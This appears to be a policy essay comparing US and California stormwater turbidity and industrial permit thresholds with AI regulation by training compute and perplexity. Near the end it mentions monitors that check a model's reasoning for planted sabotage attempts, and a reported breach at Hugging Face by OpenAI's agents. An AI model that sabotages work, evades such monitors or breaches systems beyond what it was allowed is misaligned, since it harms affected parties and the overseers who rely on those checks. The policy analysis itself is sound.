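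These readings would not have satisfied the court either. EPA had no details about the sites or their controls and had not evaluated whether the figures were useful for setting limits. The readings may include many sites where runoff was easy to control and some with active treatment. Without a record of the slope, soil, storm and controls for each reading, they can't show whether a builder on a steep clay slope could stay below 500 NTU in heavy rain.

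### The federal limit of 280 NTU

EPA was under a 2006 court order to issue national standards for construction sites. In 2008 it proposed a turbidity limit of 13 NTU for certain large sites, based on active treatment. It estimated the cost at $1.9 billion a year and the benefits it could value in dollars at $332.9 million.

The final rule, EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards for the Construction and Development Point Source* (2009), relied instead on passive treatment. Builders add a polymer to runoff as it flows through ditches or into ponds, and the polymer clumps the sediment so that it settles without the automated pumps and filters of an active system. EPA estimated that active treatment at all sites of 10 acres or more would remove 87% of the sediment and cost $9 billion a year, while passive treatment would remove 77% for about a tenth of that cost.

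The limit was a daily maximum of 280 NTU. It was to apply to sites with at least 20 acres of soil disturbed at one time starting in August 2011, and to those with at least 10 acres starting in February 2014. Days with very heavy rain were exempt. EPA expected the whole rule to cost $953 million a year once construction had recovered from the recession, and to keep about 4 billion pounds of sediment and other pollutants out of the water a year.

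EPA valued the rule's benefits at $369 million a year, excluding effects it could not put a dollar value on, such as reduced flood damage or higher property values near cleaner water. The rule cost more than twice the benefits EPA could value.

The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, estimated that the limit would cost around $10 billion a year, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *EPA Revises Construction and Development Stormwater*. That is about ten times EPA's figure for the whole rule, but close to EPA's estimate for active treatment at all larger sites. The association may have expected that builders would need active treatment to be sure of meeting 280 NTU. If so, the cost dispute and the limit itself both depended on how reliably passive treatment works, which was unknown.

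### The data error

EPA had calculated the limit from data at eight construction sites in Washington State, New York and North Carolina. Some of the data came from ponds that held water before it entered an active treatment system's filters. EPA counted those ponds as passive treatment because the water had not yet been filtered.

But when filtered water was still too cloudy to release, the active system could send it back to the pond, where it often diluted dirtier water. If a pond held water at 600 NTU and the system returned an equal volume at 60 NTU, the mixture would measure about 330 NTU, even if settling had removed nothing. Data from these ponds could therefore make passive treatment look more effective than it was. Without these ponds, EPA's dataset contained only three passive systems.

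The US Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms, raised the problem in a petition in April 2010, and the National Association of Home Builders repeated it in June. AGC (2010) said that both trade associations had already submitted the evidence in their comments on the proposed rule. In August, EPA asked the federal appeals court hearing the industry's lawsuits to cancel the limit, but the court sent the rule back to EPA with the limit still in force. According to *Court Action on Stormwater Reg Creates Confusion* in the trade magazine ENR, states renewing their permits still had to include a limit that EPA had called flawed.

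EPA suspended the limit in its *Direct Final Rule Staying Numeric Limitation for the Construction and Development Point* (2010). The agency admitted that it had "improperly interpreted the data" and noted that 16 states were expected to write the limit into permits in 2010 and 2011. The suspension took effect in January 2011, seven months before the first sites would have had to comply.

EPA based the limit on the right kind of evidence, the measured performance of a specific technology. But the data covered only eight sites, so one mistake in classifying a pond removed most of the support for the limit. With several hundred sites, the same mistake might have shifted the limit only slightly.

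### The search for better data

EPA planned to correct the number by May 2011. It sent a replacement limit to the White House for review, then withdrew it that August to collect more data on treatment performance, according to the Water Environment Federation, an association of water professionals. EPA publicly requested data in January 2012.

EPA's request summarized the considerable material that researchers, state agencies and vendors had supplied by then. One vendor described trials of a two-polymer system at 20 sites. At 16 of them, all the reported results after treatment were below 280 NTU. The other four had results between 297 and 731 NTU, though at two of them the water then passed through a basin that brought it well below the limit. The vendor sells the system, so it may have selected favorable sites.

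Other results varied more. At a housing project near Atlanta, water leaving a passive system averaged 18 NTU, but individual readings ranged from 1 to 703. Water from modified sediment traps with polymer on a North Carolina highway averaged 990 NTU over several storms. At another North Carolina site with passive treatment, turbidity peaked above 40,000 NTU in an intense storm. Cold weather, which the home builders had raised as a problem, was manageable in one trial at an Alaskan airport, where treated water averaged 248 NTU after a sediment trap and 102 after it also crossed a strip of vegetation.

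Some builders also achieved low turbidity without polymers. A demonstration site in Georgia used carefully designed ponds, berms and sand filters, and its runoff measured 30 to 80 NTU in one short, intense storm. EPA had left this site out of the 2009 calculation because it used no polymers, and now asked whether excluding it had been right.

Passive treatment could clearly reach 280 NTU and often go well below it. The data did not show how often it would fail, in which storms, or how much the failures depended on maintenance. EPA needed those answers to set a daily maximum, because a builder who exceeds the limit on five days out of 100 has violated the permit five times.

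The abandoned limit probably helped produce some of this evidence. Once builders might need a product that could meet 280 NTU, vendors had a reason to publish field trials, and opponents had a reason to look for failures. An early numeric limit can therefore prompt research even if nobody enforces it. California's action levels prompted research more directly, by making builders sample their own runoff.

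### Withdrawal in March 2014

EPA settled with the industry groups in December 2012 and agreed to propose withdrawing the limit. Its 2014 rule, *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards for the Construction and Development Point Source*, withdrew it. The agency expected to need more data before it could set a numeric limit. It also worried that such a limit might lead builders to use large sediment basins instead of smaller, dispersed measures that let rain soak into the ground.

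The rest of the 2009 rule stayed in place with some changes. Builders must control erosion and sediment, keep natural buffers around streams and other waters unless this is infeasible, and limit the pollution in water they pump out of trenches. They must begin stabilizing bare soil immediately when work on an area ends or will pause for more than 14 days. The rule also prohibits certain discharges and requires basins to drain from the surface, where the water is usually clearest. EPA (2015) lists these national requirements in a fact sheet. The 2014 version defined "infeasible" as technologically impossible, or not economically practicable in light of the industry's best practices.

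EPA reserved the old limit's paragraph numbers for a possible replacement. Neither EPA nor California appears to have set a general turbidity limit for construction sites since.

The two agencies handled monitoring differently. EPA withdrew the sampling requirement along with the 280 NTU limit, although in 2009 it had expected the sampling to make the largest category of permit holders much more accountable. The remaining federal rule is a process standard that produces no turbidity readings. EPA encouraged interested parties to keep sending data, while California's permit still required medium-risk and high-risk sites to sample their runoff and report the results.

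## California's industrial stormwater permit: action levels while data are gathered

California's 1997 industrial stormwater permit was a process standard, the kind of rule recommended by people who want procedures before numeric thresholds. Firms had to write a pollution plan, choose their own controls, sample their runoff in two storms a year and report the results. The permit was due for renewal in 2002, but the state extended it until 2014. After 17 years of sampling, the California State Water Resources Control Board concluded that it still lacked the data to set numeric limits for most industries.

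### Why the old samples were of little use

The California State Water Board's *Industrial General Permit Fact Sheet* (2014), which accompanied the replacement permit, attributes the failure to how firms collected and reported their data. Few firms used the state's online system, so the results stayed in regional offices and staff could not analyze most of them. Much of the data they could analyze was too poor for "basic statistical tests". Firms often chose unsuitable test methods, detection limits or units, and many had no adequate procedure for handling samples. California's expert panel had already called the industrial data inadequate in 2006.

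The sampling rule further limited the data. Firms had to sample in the first hour of runoff, and only after three working days of dry weather. Many storms start in the evening or early morning, when nobody is at work, and in some years some firms could not sample two eligible storms. The Board chose the first hour because runoff tends to be dirtiest then, and a high reading might show that a site needed more controls. But first-hour samples can't show how much a site discharges over a whole storm.

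The biggest gap was in data on pollution controls. Firms kept their pollution plans on site, so nobody could match a firm's readings to the measures it had taken. A limit based on what technology can achieve requires that match, as a judge had held in 2011 when he struck down California's turbidity limit for building sites. Federal standards couldn't fill the gap, because EPA had written them for only about 40 industries, less than 10% of the types of facility under the permit. Only 11 of the 40 sets covered stormwater.

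The California State Water Board said in an earlier draft that numeric limits were feasible in some circumstances, but it dropped that position. Some commenters thought that separating the data by industry would reveal usable patterns. The Board replied that most of the variation probably came from storm conditions, such as intensity, length and how wet the ground already was, but nobody had the records to check this.

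### How the 2014 permit works

Existing permit holders had to comply with the new permit from July 2015. The old permit let firms decide which practices to consider, but the new one requires a minimum set, including cleaning outdoor work areas, training staff and containing stored materials. If these are not enough, the firm must add "advanced" practices, which include roofs, treatment equipment and ponds that hold runoff on site.

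Firms now sample four storms a year, two in each half. A storm counts if it produces runoff after 48 hours with no runoff. The firm takes a sample within four hours at every point where industrial runoff leaves the site, unless several points drain the same area. Every firm tests for acidity, suspended solids, and oil and grease. A firm must also test for copper, for example, if its site is a possible source of copper and drains to water that copper has already damaged. The Board dropped the test for conductivity, partly because salty coastal air can raise the readings.

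The firm files its results and its pollution plan in a statewide online database, where regulators can compare the readings with the controls.

For suspended solids, the permit has two action levels. The annual level is an average of 100 milligrams per liter, taken from a benchmark in EPA's 2008 national permit. The instantaneous level is 400 milligrams per liter, and a firm exceeds it only if two or more readings in a year are above 400. The Board derived the instantaneous level from the poor sampling data that California firms had collected under earlier permits.

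That derivation relies on samples from the first hour, as the earlier permit required. Firms now have four hours to sample, partly because the Board wanted to avoid catching brief spikes, so a level based on first-hour readings is probably lenient when regulators apply it to later ones. The change also means that readings from before and after 2015 aren't directly comparable, so it is hard to tell from the new data whether the new permit made runoff cleaner than the old one had.

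When a firm first exceeds an action level, it enters Level 1, the milder of two response stages. It must review its practices with the help of a specially trained practitioner, improve them where necessary and file a report. If the firm exceeds an action level for the same pollutant in a later year, it enters Level 2 and must file an action plan and a technical report.

A firm can avoid further work on a pollutant by showing in its Level 2 report that the additional controls it would need are unavailable or unaffordable, that the excess comes solely from non-industrial sources, or that it comes solely from natural background. The demonstration stands unless regulators reject it. This protects firms from requirements they cannot meet, but it also means that a weak demonstration can succeed because an overworked agency did not read it.

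### One workshop over two years

Suppose a metal workshop has a single outfall. In its first year, its four samples contain 60, 450, 90 and 80 milligrams of suspended solids per liter. The average is 170, so the workshop has exceeded the annual level. It has not exceeded the instantaneous level, because only one reading is above 400. The practitioner finds that trucks are tracking mud across an unpaved yard, and the owner lays gravel and starts sweeping weekly.

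The next year's readings are 50, 130, 210 and 70. The average has fallen to 115, still above 100, so the workshop enters Level 2. The owner must now plan a further measure, perhaps a settling tank, or show that one of the three exceptions applies.

A single storm caused the first exceedance, since the other three readings average only 77. Stormwater varies so much that four samples can easily mislead. Assuming independent storms, the lognormal curve that regulators often use, and a standard deviation as large as the average, a site with a true long-run average of 70 would have a four-sample average above 100 in roughly one year out of six. A site with a true average of 150 would stay below 100 in about one year out of four. Errors of this size are tolerable because a first exceedance leads only to a review and a report.

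The instantaneous level adds nothing for this workshop, because two readings above 400 out of four would push the average above 200 anyway. It matters on larger sites. A firm with eight outfalls and four storms has 32 readings, and if two of them are 450 and the rest are 60, the average is only 84, but the two high readings still exceed the instantaneous level. The firm can avoid this because the permit lets a laboratory mix samples from up to four similar outfalls. One sample at 450 mixed with three at 60 measures about 158.

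### What the data have shown

The counts for suspended solids in the Board's 2018 amendments to the fact sheet cover eight watersheds in the Los Angeles region, not the whole state.

| Year (July to June) | Facilities with data | Above the annual level | Above the instantaneous level | Samples at 400 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 278 | 53 (19%) | 11 | 47 of 1,240 (3.8%) |
| 2016–17 | 312 | 28 (9%) | 5 | 21 of 1,604 (1.3%) |
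| 2017–18 | 195 | 22 (11%) | 2 | 12 of 669 (1.8%) |

The share of facilities above the annual level halved after the first year, as one would expect if Level 1 reviews worked, but the figures don't establish that facilities improved. These facilities share the same weather, so a year of gentler storms would lower readings at nearly all of them at once. The group of facilities also changed from year to year. The last year's data were probably incomplete when staff made the count, since facilities had filed an average of only 3.4 samples each, compared with 5.1 the year before.

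The data do show that the worst pollution came from a few facilities. All 17 readings above 1,000 milligrams per liter came from nine facilities, and the highest was 12,000. An inspector could visit all nine in a week or two, so the database is already useful for enforcement, even if it never supports a limit.

Staff had compiled these counts for a different purpose, which was to learn whether a laboratory could measure banned pesticides such as DDT and other long-lasting chemicals that cling to sediment. Several of the watersheds have targets for these chemicals. The laboratory would need at least 30 grams of sediment, and the dirtiest runoff sample contained only 12 grams per liter. The Board therefore decided that a firm that meets the ordinary requirements for suspended solids has done enough about the chemicals too. The permit's sampling will not show how good a proxy suspended solids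 are for the chemicals.

It is doubtful that the new data can support a technology-based limit. They improve on the old data because staff can now see readings and controls together. But the Board decided not to require flow meters and automatic samplers because it judged that the costs outweighed the limited benefits. At many sites rain runs off in a sheet, and building channels to measure it could cost from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars per facility. The Board also expected to learn about the cost and engineering of controls from the reports that firms file after exceedances. It will therefore learn most from firms whose controls fell short, whereas EPA bases its limits on well-run sites.

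### The limits that did follow

The numeric limits the Board added in 2018 came from pollution budgets for lakes and rivers, not from the new data. When a lake or river fails its quality standard, regulators work out how much of a pollutant it can absorb and divide that amount among the sources. The Board reviewed 36 of these budgets and decided how each should apply to industrial sites. Where a budget set a concentration for industrial stormwater leaving a site, the Board generally made that concentration a limit.

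Phosphorus may not exceed 0.16 milligrams per liter in runoff to Echo Park Lake in Los Angeles, for example, but the limit for Puddingstone Reservoir is 0.40. Identical firms that drain to different lakes can therefore face different limits. As with the instantaneous action levels, two readings above the limit in a year count as an exceedance, but an exceedance of these limits can bring mandatory minimum penalties.

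The Board based these limits on the water quality each lake needs, so it did not have to show what any treatment system could achieve. It could therefore set them without a baseline of industrial performance, though somebody first had to study each lake. The Board also gave some limits a start date. Until then, an interim value serves as an action level, which the limit later replaces automatically. Firms know in advance which limit will apply and when, and nobody has to decide years later whether the data are good enough.

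### EPA's report-only monitoring

EPA's national industrial permit applies where EPA, rather than a state, issues stormwater permits. Starting in 2021, it required some firms to sample for acidity, suspended solids and chemical oxygen demand (a measure of organic matter) and report the results. This "report-only" monitoring has no thresholds, so a high reading does not require the firm to do anything.

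California tried something similar in 2018. A firm there can now comply by building a system that captures the runoff from all but the largest storms. It must still sample any runoff that leaves the site, but regulators may use the results only to judge whether this way of complying protects the water, not as evidence of a violation.

Firms have less to lose from honest sampling when measurement is separated from enforcement. They still have an incentive to find low numbers, because an industry that reports high ones may face a stricter permit next time. Report-only monitoring also triggers no action at a badly polluted site unless some other rule applies. It therefore suits pollutants for which regulators can wait a few years to set a threshold, provided they eventually set one.

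That step is late for EPA's permit. EPA proposed a replacement covering 30 industrial sectors in December 2024, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes 2026 Stormwater Multi-Sector General Permit for Industrial Activities*, but the 2021 permit expired on February 28, 2026, before EPA issued the new one. EPA continued the old terms for firms that already had coverage, but new facilities could not join and had to seek individual permits or certify that rain did not touch their industrial materials, as the consultancy ALL4's *New U.S. EPA Multi-Sector General Permit* explains. Lucus (2026) reported in March 2026, in *EPA temporarily extends 2021 MSGP coverage*, that the extension would last until EPA issued a new permit.

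California's 1997 permit stayed in force for 12 years past its renewal date, and its replacement was due to expire in June 2020, according to the California State Water Board's *Industrial General Permit Order*. Such delays weaken the case for setting numbers later, because a plan to collect data during one permit term and choose a threshold in the next works only if the next permit arrives on time.

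### Wagner's critique

The law professor Wendy Wagner (2006), in *Stormy Regulation*, argued that permits of this kind discourage firms from finding out what they discharge. She was writing about the federal program, in which each firm surveyed its own site, wrote its own plan and inspected its own compliance. A firm knows far more than any regulator about what it stores, spills and washes off its yard. But EPA accepted estimates of likely pollutants from firms that had no measurements, while a firm that had them was required to disclose them and could face stricter controls than a neighbor that hadn't sampled.

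The firm also had good reason to write a vague plan, because an inspector would struggle to show that it had failed to carry out "regular" inspections or "good housekeeping". Firms had no incentive to choose a more effective plan than they had to. Where sampling was compulsory, staff could choose which storm to sample and when to take the sample during the first half hour. A high result usually required the firm only to revise its own plan.

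Outsiders could do little to correct this. Oregon had one inspector for 1,500 sites. Members of the public could request a firm's plan, but they generally couldn't check it without entering private land. Many firms hadn't applied for a permit at all. In Maine, about 330 of the roughly 1,500 businesses that probably needed one had applied.

Wagner wanted government staff to do the sampling and permit fees to pay for it. Trained teams would take several samples during a storm, from the runoff and the waters it enters, and would move on once they had found and fixed a problem. Firms would keep their pollution plans, but someone independent would check whether the plans worked. She conceded that even this monitoring would have large errors, because runoff varies so much.

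Defenders of self-monitoring reply that most firms do not need many measurements to know what to do. Commenters on California's permit argued that inspectors and staff can see most sources of pollution, and that heavy monitoring costs more than it is worth. They also argued that many permit holders are small businesses without the training to sample accurately. The Board largely agreed with the commenters. EPA has long held that firms should be able to choose the practices best suited to their sites.

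This reply is persuasive for an oil stain or an uncovered scrap heap, which anyone can see and fix, but it doesn't address dissolved metals, which are often invisible, or the regulator's need to learn what controls achieve.

The 2014 permit meets some of Wagner's objections. Firms must sample, use standard methods and publish the results, and failing to carry out an adequate monitoring plan is a violation. She had already credited California with leading other states on monitoring. But the firm's own staff or consultants still collect the samples and choose which storms to sample, and the time allowed for sampling has grown from one hour to four. The number of firms was also uncertain, since the Board expected between 10,000 and 30,000 to register or claim an exemption.

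A rule that relies on an AI company's own count of misuse would have the same weakness unless it also specified how hard the company must search.

### When practices can replace numbers

Environmental groups have also challenged practice-based permits in court. The California Court of Appeal's *Divers' Environmental Conservation Organization v. State Water Resources Control Board* (2006) concerned a 2002 permit for US Navy facilities that drain to San Diego Bay. The permit required the Navy to write a pollution plan and required that test organisms be able to survive in its discharge. It also set benchmarks for copper and zinc, and if the Navy exceeded one, it had to review and improve its practices. The environmental group argued that federal rules required numeric limits for individual pollutants, or at least a finding that such limits were infeasible.

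The court rejected both arguments. Federal rules let a permit rely on practices when numeric limits are infeasible, but they separately allow it for stormwater control, so the regulator did not have to prove infeasibility first. The court also held that required practices can count as limits designed to protect water quality. A regulator in California can therefore choose a process standard for stormwater even where it could have set a numeric limit.

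Divers' raised an objection close to Wagner's, that the permit left too much to the Navy's discretion. The judges replied that an 18-page attachment specified what the plan had to contain and that the regulator could order changes. That answers the legal question of whether the agency had handed its job to the Navy. The court did not have to decide the practical question of whether anyone would read the plan closely enough to order changes.

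The copper and zinc benchmarks were also more lenient than the bay's water-quality standards. The court accepted this because the benchmarks only determined when the Navy had to act and did not permit it to violate the standards. The regulator could still take enforcement action if the standards were violated.

### San Francisco v. EPA

A 2025 US Supreme Court decision about San Francisco's Oceanside treatment plant limits one version of that backstop. The plant handles sewage and stormwater for about 250,000 people. In 2019 its permit gained two terms that made the city responsible for the condition of the water it discharges into. According to Courthouse News, EPA argued that it used such general terms only when it lacked the information to write specific ones, so it was defending them as a way to regulate before the data exist.

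The majority held that the Clean Water Act does not allow this. EPA has to determine what a discharger must do, and can't just prescribe the result. Justice Samuel Alito objected that a city could follow every specific rule and still face "crushing penalties" if the water fell below standard, according to the Daily Journal's *Supreme Court limits EPA authority over water quality standards*. The problem is worst where many parties discharge into the same water, because one that does everything right can still be liable for what the others do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned in dissent that EPA might find it harder to issue permits at all without this tool, according to The Washington Times (2025). An appeals court later struck the two terms from the city's permit.

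*Supreme Court Decides City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental* (2025), from the law firm Faegre Drinker, explains that EPA can still require specific practices because the Court rejected San Francisco's broader claim that every such permit term must limit the discharge itself. EPA can also still cap the concentration of a pollutant in a firm's own runoff. Applied to AI, the ruling would count against making one company liable for the total number of AI-assisted cyberattacks, but not against capping that company's own misuse rate. But the decision interprets one water statute, and a legislature writing an AI law could choose differently.

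California's industrial permit has a clause much like the ones the Court rejected. A firm's runoff must not "cause or contribute to" a violation of water-quality standards, whatever its sampling results. The Board based this clause on state law as well as the federal act, so it may survive. If it doesn't, a firm that responds properly to every exceedance could keep polluting a stream that has no numeric limit of its own, and regulators would have to write more specific requirements before they could stop it.

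## Training compute and perplexity: thresholds on quantities that can already be measured

Nobody can directly measure how much harm a new AI model will do, so legislators in the EU and California set thresholds on training compute as a proxy. California's industrial permit similarly allows suspended solids as a proxy for banned pesticides that laboratories can hardly measure in runoff. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure training compute and perplexity precisely, but nobody has established how much danger corresponds to a given value of either.

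### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26 operations

Compute thresholds are set in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. Three prominent rules have used this measure.

| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The EU presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra safety duties | In force; the duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
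| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report its training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |

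A developer may cross any of these thresholds as long as it accepts the duties that follow, so none of them is a numeric limit. A developer above the EU's threshold can also argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. SB 53 has no such exceptions, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the law's definition of a frontier model whatever it can do.

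Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on can estimate its compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go into making a prediction, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterward. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

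6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's training compute for the model was almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and well under half of California's threshold of 10^26. Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California doesn't classify it as a frontier model, though neither legislature had measured a difference in danger between 10^25 and 10^26.

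The formula covers only pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Both laws also count later training, and the EU counts the computation used to generate artificial training data. Outsiders can rarely estimate those amounts, so a regulator needs the developer's records.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends these thresholds as an easy way to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, and regulators can check it against records of chips and cloud services. Large training runs are also so expensive that a high threshold spares most universities and small firms. As in Koessler's paper on risk thresholds, compute is only the first filter, and capability tests should determine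 a model's safeguards.

A threshold can be a useful filter even if it relies on a rough proxy for risk. Suppose 100 companies each train a model, and five of the models exceed the threshold. If two of those five prove harmless, the regulator has wasted money on two sets of tests. Missing a dangerous model among the other 95 is more serious, because nobody examines it. This is a reason to set the threshold low, provided the duties just above it are light.

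*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing that a coalition led by the United States and China use FLOP thresholds to restrict the scale of training and track AI chips to verify compliance. Errors would have serious consequences, because the cap would block a useful, harmless model that needed a large run and permit a dangerous one that a developer had found a way to train below the threshold. The paper says the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledges that new development methods could weaken it.

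### What the count misses

Cohere, a company that builds language models, argued in a 2024 primer that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of compute, such as cleaning their data, improving the model's design or training a small model on a large one's answers.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with wide uncertainty. If that rate held, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when the US order came out in October 2023 would have needed about 4 × 10^24 three years later. A model with the same abilities would therefore have been at the US threshold in 2023 and below even the EU's threshold in 2026.

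A threshold on training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses after training. Since 2024, developers have improved their models greatly by having them write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 100,000 tokens on a problem instead of 1,000 uses roughly a hundred times as much computation, but its training total stays the same. A law could count this computation too, but the total would then depend on how each customer used the model, so the developer could no longer know before training whether its model would exceed the threshold.

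Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, counts toward both legal totals. But it can add a lot of capability with a modest number of operations, so counting it doesn't restore the link between compute and capability.

### How the lines have held up

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far less. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, they included models that had advanced the frontier of AI ability. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

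This is strong evidence against 10^26 as the only test. SB 53 requires developers to publish reports on new frontier models and to report incidents involving frontier models, so neither duty applies to a very capable model below the threshold. McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. The incident was presumably the breach by OpenAI's agents that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* mentions.

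Outsiders could not easily have noticed the problem, because companies rarely volunteer figures for training compute or cost. In 2025 Anthropic did correct the business professor Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison 2025). When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed from the company's total computing supply that training had used about 10^27 operations, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Mythos may be one of the exceptions to McCandlish's statement. If it isn't, Greenblatt's well-informed guess was at least ten times too high. McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

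Neither the EU nor California appears to have changed its threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly affect other companies. But if compute requirements keep halving every eight months, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 27 months of progress.

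Both laws allow for revision. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions, but the legislature would have to act on the advice. Revisions can stay overdue for a long time, as California's stormwater permits show. A compute threshold needs either a fixed schedule for lowering it or another way to cover capable models that fall below it.

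### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

OpenAI proposed on November 30, 2026 that AI developers jointly limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman present this in *People must remain in control of the future* as a way to preserve individual agency and human control. The limits could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, with perplexity and other evaluations as the common benchmarks.

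OpenAI had a commercial reason to want other developers to stop too. According to A News, it had stopped training and testing its strongest models in September while it worked on safety and security, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so. If every developer stopped at the same point, none would fall behind by being careful.

The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training a predictor on a huge body of data, so developers should track how good the predictor is. He wanted an industry standard that would set a first limit, state what developers must achieve before crossing it, and eventually add further limits. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that his example of such an achievement was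 a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

In a hypothetical case, the limit might be a score of 0.70, where lower scores mean better prediction, and the condition might be a monitor that catches 99 of every 100 planted attempts at sabotage. A developer whose monitor caught only 90 could not train a model below 0.70 until the monitor improved. Choosing the right number matters much more under this scheme than under the EU's compute threshold, because crossing the EU threshold brings extra work, while a developer that reached this limit without a good enough monitor would have to stop training.

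Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). The November 30 proposal contained no number either.

### How perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, a tester runs it on a text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely options each time. Two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 also give 4, because the square root of 1/2 × 1/8 is 1/4. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

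OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

The score depends heavily on the test text. OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code contains many brackets and repeated names that are easy to predict, so the same model would probably score worse on a novel. If some of the test text got into the training data, the score would improve without the model getting better at predicting other text.

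Perplexity also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the word "stormwater" a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits it into "storm" and "water" and gives each part a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. A limit of 10 would separate these models although they predict the word equally well. O’Shei (2026) raises this objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* and prefers to test what models do in isolated environments, since perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a password that lets software use an online service).

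Testers can solve the splitting problem by converting the probability of the whole text into bits and dividing by its length in bytes, the units computers use to store it. A probability of 1/16 is 4 bits and "stormwater" is 10 bytes, so both models score 0.4 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure for future comparisons between companies. Microsoft had already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the two companies' scores are directly comparable because they split text in the same way.

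Bits per byte still depends on the test text. The curve Anthropic published on December 4 measures loss on the company's own data, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A common limit would need a common test text, which an independent party would have to keep secret from every developer.

### How closely the score follows ability

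Perplexity reflects a model's improvement even when a more efficient pretraining method lets the developer use less compute. For this reason, a staff member at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called perplexity much better than compute alone, though they doubted it was exactly the right measure.

Loss misses most of what happens after pretraining. This was the main point of a reply by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss describes the raw pretrained model and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many capability tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

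| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Three versions of Claude Sonnet similarly scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

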